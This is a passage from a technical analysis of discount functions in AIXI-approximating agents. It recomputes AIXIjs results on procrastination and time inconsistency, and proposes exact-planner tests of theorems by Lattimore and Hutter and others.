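- The formal description has seven states, which would make each trip seven steps long and give a far-sighted agent 28,000 in 200 steps. The reported 33,000 requires trips of six steps.
- The short-sighted agent's total of 792 is 198 small rewards, although the run had 200 steps. The example code for AIXIjs produces one percept before the agent's first action, which could account for one of the missing rewards.
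- Lamont and colleagues say that a planning depth of 7 is the minimum needed to notice the large reward, which arrives at the sixth action.
- They count 200 inconsistent actions in 200 steps, but the first action has no earlier plan to contradict.

If the planner saw the large reward one step later than it should, the geometric agent would switch at 0.44 instead of 0.36. If it saw the reward two steps late, the agent would switch at almost exactly 0.50, where the published agent was erratic. But then a power agent with a depth of 7 could never see the large reward, and procrastination would still not begin until $\kappa = 4.3$.

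The runs may also have used different parameters from the printed ones. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1, hyperbolic procrastination would begin at $\kappa \approx 1.47$. That is much closer to 1.8, but the agent would then procrastinate at every higher value too. Different rewards could also move the threshold to 1.8, but the large reward would have to be 60 times the small one instead of 250 times. The totals of 792 and 33,000 rule this out, at least for the runs they come from, because they fit rewards of 4 and 1,000.

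Running commit 3911d73 with an exact planner instead of ρUCT would help distinguish these explanations. If the thresholds moved to 0.36 and 8.13, the cause would be the search. If they did not change, the cause would be in the weights or the environment.

### Settings that do show procrastination

A perfect planner does procrastinate in this environment if the small reward is large enough. For any small reward $r$ and a large reward of 1,000, the condition for waiting becomes

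$$6r\,(1+5\kappa) > 1000$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this requires $r$ to be above 27.8, so a small reward of 30 is enough. At a planning depth of 10 and with exponent 1, the best plans for each possible delay have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| 1111110000 | 181.0 |
| 0111111000 | 182.9 |
| 0011111100 | 176.3 |
| 0001111110 | 169.1 |
| 0000111111 | 162.5 |
| 0000000000 | 87.9 |

The agent takes the small reward and plans to set off along the chain at the next step. But taking that reward returns it to the start, and hyperbolic weights depend only on the delay, so the same table applies at the next step. It therefore makes the same plan, 0111111000, at every step. After 200 steps it has collected a total reward of 6,000, compared with 33,000 for an agent that goes round the chain.

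At the start of the chain, a geometric agent with $g = 0.7$ gives the large reward a weight of 0.168, almost the same as the hyperbolic agent's 0.167. But setting off is worth 177 to the geometric agent and waiting one step only 153, so it sets off at once. The two agents differ in how they weigh one more step of delay.

The margin of 1.9 between setting off and waiting is only about 1% of the value, so ρUCT might miss it. Checking all 1,024 plans avoids the problem. Raising the small reward to 35 also helps, since waiting one step is then worth 6.2 more than setting off and 4.7 more than waiting two steps.

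Whether the agent procrastinates also depends on its planning depth. With a small reward of 30, it procrastinates at any depth from 7 to 11. At a depth of 12, its plan can include a second large reward if it sets off immediately, which is enough to make it go. The procrastination in this example therefore depends on both the hyperbolic weights and the limited lookahead. Limited lookahead alone is not enough, because the geometric agent doesn't procrastinate at the same depths.

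A growing horizon is also easy to show with the original rewards of 4 and 1,000 if the exponent is much larger than 1.01. With $\beta = 10$ a perfect planner switches at step 8, and with $\beta = 50$ at step 48. In the second case it would collect 47 small rewards and 25 large ones in 200 steps, for a total of 25,188. Weights such as $48^{-50}$ are far too small for ρUCT's exploration constant. Dividing all the weights at each step by the weight of the current reward keeps the values in the tree on the same scale throughout the run, without changing which plan is best.

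## Which other results a simulator could reproduce

In the published AIXIjs runs, it's hard to separate the effect of the discount function from the planner's errors. Many theorems on discounting allow cleaner tests because their environments are small enough to solve exactly. Unless a source is named, the predictions below are new calculations from the theorems and the stated rewards.

### Exact planning as a control

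*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) notes that, with more samples, ρUCT's estimates converge to the value of the best plan over the planning depth. More samples don't extend that depth, so ρUCT still ignores any rewards beyond it.

Each test should therefore use three planners: ρUCT, an exact planner with the same depth, and an exact planner that looks far enough ahead for the remaining discount weight not to matter. Differences between ρUCT and the exact planner of the same depth come from sampling, while differences between the two exact planners come from depth. If two agents both use the longer exact planner, any difference between them comes from their discount functions.

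The exact planner uses dynamic programming. It starts at the last step and works backwards, storing the best value for each state at each time. For the six-step chain and 10,000 time steps, it stores only 60,000 values. An agent with inconsistent preferences has to repeat the calculation at every step with its new weights.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use exact optimisation for a similar reason. They want to separate what curiosity rewards encourage an agent to do from how hard the best policy is to learn. For part of this work, they compute three-step policies for 22 sets of four or eight possible environments, without any training.

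### Two dated rewards

The proof of the characterisation theorem by Lattimore and Hutter contains a test. The agent's actions have no effect until step 6, when it chooses between a reward of $r$ immediately and a reward of 1 at step 7. The proof takes the ratio of step 7's discount weight to step 6's at two different ages of the agent and sets $r$ halfway between the two values. With hyperbolic weights and $\kappa = \beta = 1$, the ratio is 6/7 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 6, so $r$ is about 0.68.

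The hyperbolic agent should plan to wait at steps 1 to 4. It should then switch to the smaller reward at step 5 and take it at step 6. A geometric agent with $g = 0.9$ and a power agent with $\beta = 2$ should plan to wait at every step, and then wait as planned.

The simulator has to store the plan from every step. Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier. That comparison would miss the inconsistency in this test, because the agent changes its plan at step 5 and follows the new plan at step 6. It would detect the inconsistency with $r = 0.58$, halfway between the ratios at steps 5 and 6, because the agent would then change its plan only at step 6.

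A planning depth below 7 can produce a false reversal. At step 1, with a depth of 6, even the geometric agent sees only the smaller reward and plans to take it. At step 2 the larger reward is within its planning depth, so it changes its plan even though its discount is consistent.

### Endless delay

A simulator could test procrastination in the environment with a single reward, worth $t/(t+1)$ if the agent collects it at step $t$. An agent with a constant horizon of 2 should never collect. A geometric agent with $g = 0.9$ and a planning depth of 2 should collect 3/4 at step 3. Both agents look equally far ahead and differ only in how they weight future rewards. The simulator would record the step at which each agent collects, if it does.

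ρUCT would give the wrong answer here. It values waiting by averaging over its samples, and in at least one of them the agent waits twice and earns nothing within its horizon. Waiting has only a small advantage, which shrinks as the reward grows. With 600 samples per decision and a new tree at each step, that one bad sample is enough to make the agent collect by step 24 at the latest. An experimenter might conclude that the theory was wrong.

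An exact planner avoids this, but if it uses ordinary floating-point numbers, neighbouring rewards round to the same number after roughly 100 million steps, and the result then depends on how the program breaks ties. Using exact fractions prevents the rounding.

### Loss against the continuity bound

Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem bounds the value an agent loses when its planner looks only $N$ steps ahead. A simulator could test this by running an exact planner at each depth, calculating the loss compared with unlimited planning, and plotting it next to the bound.

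A simulator could start with the six-step chain. Dividing its rewards of 4 and 1,000 by 1,000 puts them between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes. With geometric weights and $g = 0.9$, planning to any depth up to 5 doesn't reach the large reward, and the agent loses 12.2% of the total weight. From depth 6 onwards it loses nothing. The upper bound on the loss under the full discount falls only from 83% at depth 5 to 78% at depth 6, so the bound can be far above the loss in a particular environment.

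Greater depth should not help in the environment with growing rewards and no discounting. An agent of depth $N$ has a loss of $N/(N+1)$, measured with the truncated weights of step 1, which rises from 2/3 at depth 2 to 10/11 at depth 10.

A third test is Lattimore and Hutter's own example, for which a correct simulator should give a loss of 9.9, close to the bound of 10.02. The rewards for entering the branch later are $1-\alpha$, $1-\alpha^2$, $1-\alpha^3$ and so on. With $\alpha = 0.01$, ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds $1-\alpha^9$ to 1, so this test also needs exact fractions.

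If a measured loss exceeds the bound, the likely explanations are a bug or an environment that violates the theorem's assumptions, such as a chain whose rewards still go up to 1,000.

### Three responses to changing preferences

In a short game, a simulator can compute the naive, precommitted and subgame-perfect policies without sampling. It could be tested on two of the earlier examples, the one with three outcomes, where foresight helps, and the one with a single reward that grows from 0.2 to 1.0, where foresight hurts. Under the first step's weights, the three policies should be worth 5, 9 and 8 in the first example and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the second. Reproducing both results would show that the program doesn't simply assume foresight is better. With geometric weights, all three policies should have the same value in each example.

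An ordinary planner stores one number for each future situation. To find the subgame-perfect policy, backward induction has to store the expected reward at every later step instead, because each earlier self weights those rewards differently.

The result can also depend on which step is chosen as the last. In the environment with growing rewards and a constant horizon of 2, backward induction over 100 steps gives a reward of 2/3, but over 101 steps it gives 1/2. An experimenter who tried only one length would miss the second equilibrium.

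### A growing horizon on the six-step chain

Lamont and colleagues used the chain to show that an agent with power discounting becomes more far-sighted with age. With their exponent of 1.01 and a large reward 250 times the small one, an agent that plans exactly heads for the large reward from the first step. At this exponent, the test can show the change with age only if the two rewards are much closer in size.

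Compare one trip round the chain with six small rewards over the same period. At age $k$, the trip is better if the ratio of the large reward $L$ to the small reward $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{L}{s} > \sum_{i=0}^{5}\left(\frac{k+5}{k+i}\right)^{1.01}$$

The right-hand side is 14.9 at step 1 and falls towards 6 as the agent ages, so the result of this comparison changes with age only if the ratio is between 6 and about 15. At a ratio of 10, it changes at step 3.

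But an agent can also take one more small reward before setting off. Waiting delays every later trip by a step, so the second column of ratios below assumes that the agent keeps going round the chain once it starts.

| Step | Ratio needed to beat six small rewards | Ratio needed to beat waiting one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

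At a ratio of 10, an exact agent with unlimited foresight takes four small rewards, then sets off at step 5. Its first move changes with age only at ratios from 6 to about 25.

Lamont and colleagues used a depth of 7 for power weights. At that depth, even an exact planner waits until step 8 to leave. Its plan can include only one large reward whether it leaves now or at the next step, so it ignores the delay to later trips. From step 2 to step 7, it plans to take one more small reward and then leave. Lamont and colleagues' comparison would count the actions at steps 3 to 7 as inconsistent, although power weights are time-consistent.

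The right measurement is the step at which the agent first sets off, because total reward is misleading here. With rewards of 100 and 1,000, the agent with a depth of 7 collects 32,700 in 200 steps, while one with unlimited foresight collects 32,400.

### When a power agent tries an unknown arm

A simulator could use the first bandit from the discussion of exploration, which has a safe arm with reward 0.6 and one untried arm, to test how discounting affects learning. A power agent with $\beta = 2$ should first pull the untried arm at step 26. A hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ should keep postponing the pull, and a geometric agent with $g = 0.9$ should never plan it. The simulator needs to record both the first pull and the plan at each step, because the hyperbolic and geometric agents take the same actions and differ only in their plans.

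The planning depth has a large effect on the power agent, even with an exact planner:

| Planning depth | First pull of the unknown arm |
|---|---|
| 13 or less | Never |
| 14 | Step 351 |
| 20 | Step 39 |
| 27 or more | Step 26 |

A planner of depth 13 includes only 12 steps after the current one. The expected gain from those steps is at most 0.48, less than the initial loss of 0.5, so the planner doesn't explore at any age. Raising the probability that the unknown arm is good from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the loss from testing it. The first pull of that arm should then come at step 6, and a depth of 7 is enough.

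### Thompson sampling and the 2017 experiments

A simulator can also test how the length of Thompson sampling's blocks affects learning. In the six-step chain, for example, an agent might give a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that there is a large reward at the end. The reward is there, but the agent learns nothing until it reaches the end. When it draws the other hypothesis, it takes the small reward and returns to the start.

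| Steps between draws | Average steps until the agent finds the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111,110 |
| 2 | 2,220 |
| 3 | 330 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 114 |
| 459 | 4,137 |

If the agent draws at every step, it has to draw the right hypothesis six times in a row. If it draws only once per effective horizon, which is 459 steps for $g = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it wastes many steps on each wrong hypothesis. The results are random, so this test needs many runs. It also needs a planning depth of at least 6 at every block length. Otherwise the agent can't plan far enough ahead to reach the reward, even when it believes the reward is there.

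In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) encountered this problem in larger environments. They placed agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agents were given the maze's layout but not the location of that square. They used geometric weights with $g = 0.99$, a planning depth of 6 and 600 samples per decision. As elsewhere in AIXIjs, the Thompson sampling agent used the planning depth as its block length.

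Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling earned less reward than the Bayesian agent AIξ, and its results varied widely. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. The agent walks to the square it has sampled and waits there until the block ends, which is a slow way to search. If that square is more than six steps away, it is beyond the planner's horizon, so the agent does nothing useful. Even without walls, 72 of the 100 squares are more than six steps from the starting corner.

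The gap between Thompson sampling and AIξ narrowed when both agents had a depth of 10 and 100 milliseconds per decision. A time limit favors Thompson sampling because it plans with one hypothesis, while AIξ plans with a mixture of up to 100. But this experiment changed both the depth and the computing budget, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Thompson sampling's poor result doesn't contradict the theorem that it is asymptotically optimal, because the theorem assumes that the agent plans exactly and follows each sampled hypothesis for a full effective horizon.

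The planner affected AIξ too. AIξ did worse when the square always gave a reward than when it gave one three-quarters of the time, although the first task is easier to learn. Aslanides and colleagues attribute this to the short planning depth. The agent rules out hypotheses quickly, and the few that remain may all place the reward farther away than it can plan.

### From Monte Carlo AIXI to newer programs

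Veness and colleagues wrote the first practical approximation of AIXI in 2009. Their program combined ρUCT with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages the predictions of a huge number of models that each use a limited stretch of recent history. The agent learned small games and mazes from experience, and played a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

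The program gave equal weight to rewards over a fixed number of steps, so it used constant-horizon discounting. The horizon ranged from 2 steps for a simple poker game to 12 for a 4 × 4 grid. Planning so few steps ahead rarely favours exploration, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random with a probability that decreased over time. They list the computation needed for proper Bayesian exploration and the restricted class of models as the method's two main limitations.

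They also compared ρUCT with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then follows random play. The two did about equally well in most of the tasks. The exception was a task where the agent has to listen for a tiger before it stands up and opens a door. There, ρUCT earned an average reward of 3.97 per step and the simpler planner earned −0.97. The tasks where both planners did about equally well need little planning, which makes them poor tests of a discount function, because agents with very different horizons may act the same way.

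Newer programs have focused on speed and prediction. Kim and Lee compared a version of their AIQI agent with an existing Python version of Monte Carlo AIXI on three of the original tasks. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time. They kept the original planning depths but cut the number of simulations per decision from 500 to 200 in two tasks and to 40 in the third. They acknowledge that Monte Carlo AIXI can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

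*Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, January 2026) announced Infotheory, a library that includes an extensible Monte Carlo AIXI framework. Two months later, *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) reported that Infotheory's agent ran faster and used less memory than both the Python version and the original C++ program in every configuration tested. The documentation for *infotheory 1.1.1* lists neural networks and context tree weighting among the predictors. A faster program could plan to a greater depth, which matters more for the bandit test than better predictions.

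### What no run can show

A simulator can't run AIXI with Solomonoff's prior, because no program can compute that prior. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but there is no way to tell how much error remains. Experiments therefore use a small set of hypotheses or a restricted class of models. In one AIXIjs demonstration, for example, the agent is 99% sure that the neighbouring squares are traps, so it never moves and never finds out that they are safe. This shows how a bad prior can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring, but not whether a natural choice of universal machine would produce such a prior.

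A simulator also can't reproduce theorems about the limit of infinite time. The AIXIjs instructions by Aslanides and colleagues include commands for comparing Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a grid in runs of 200 steps. These runs can show which agent learns faster in that grid, but not whether an agent's value eventually approaches the optimum, because any behaviour over the first 200 steps is compatible with any behaviour afterwards.

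Longer runs can even suggest the wrong limit. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or play with a display that reveals nothing about it. An agent rewarded for gaining information chooses to find out, for every finite horizon and every geometric discount factor below 1. But with no discounting and infinite time, every policy gains the same two bits, because an agent that only listens also becomes almost certain eventually. Runs with longer and longer horizons would all show the same preference, even though it disappears in the limit.

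Simulator runs can refute a claim about all environments but can't establish it, as with time consistency. Lamont and colleagues ran 11 hyperbolic discount functions, all of them time-inconsistent, and ten produced no inconsistent actions. A refutation also needs an exact planner with enough depth, because other planners can produce false reversals like those on the chain.

A single calculation proves that the hyperbolic agent will procrastinate forever on the chain with a small reward of 30, because the agent faces the same decision at every step. In the environment with growing rewards, no situation repeats, so the proof needs the inequality $(t+1)/(t+2) > t/(t+1)$ for every $t$.
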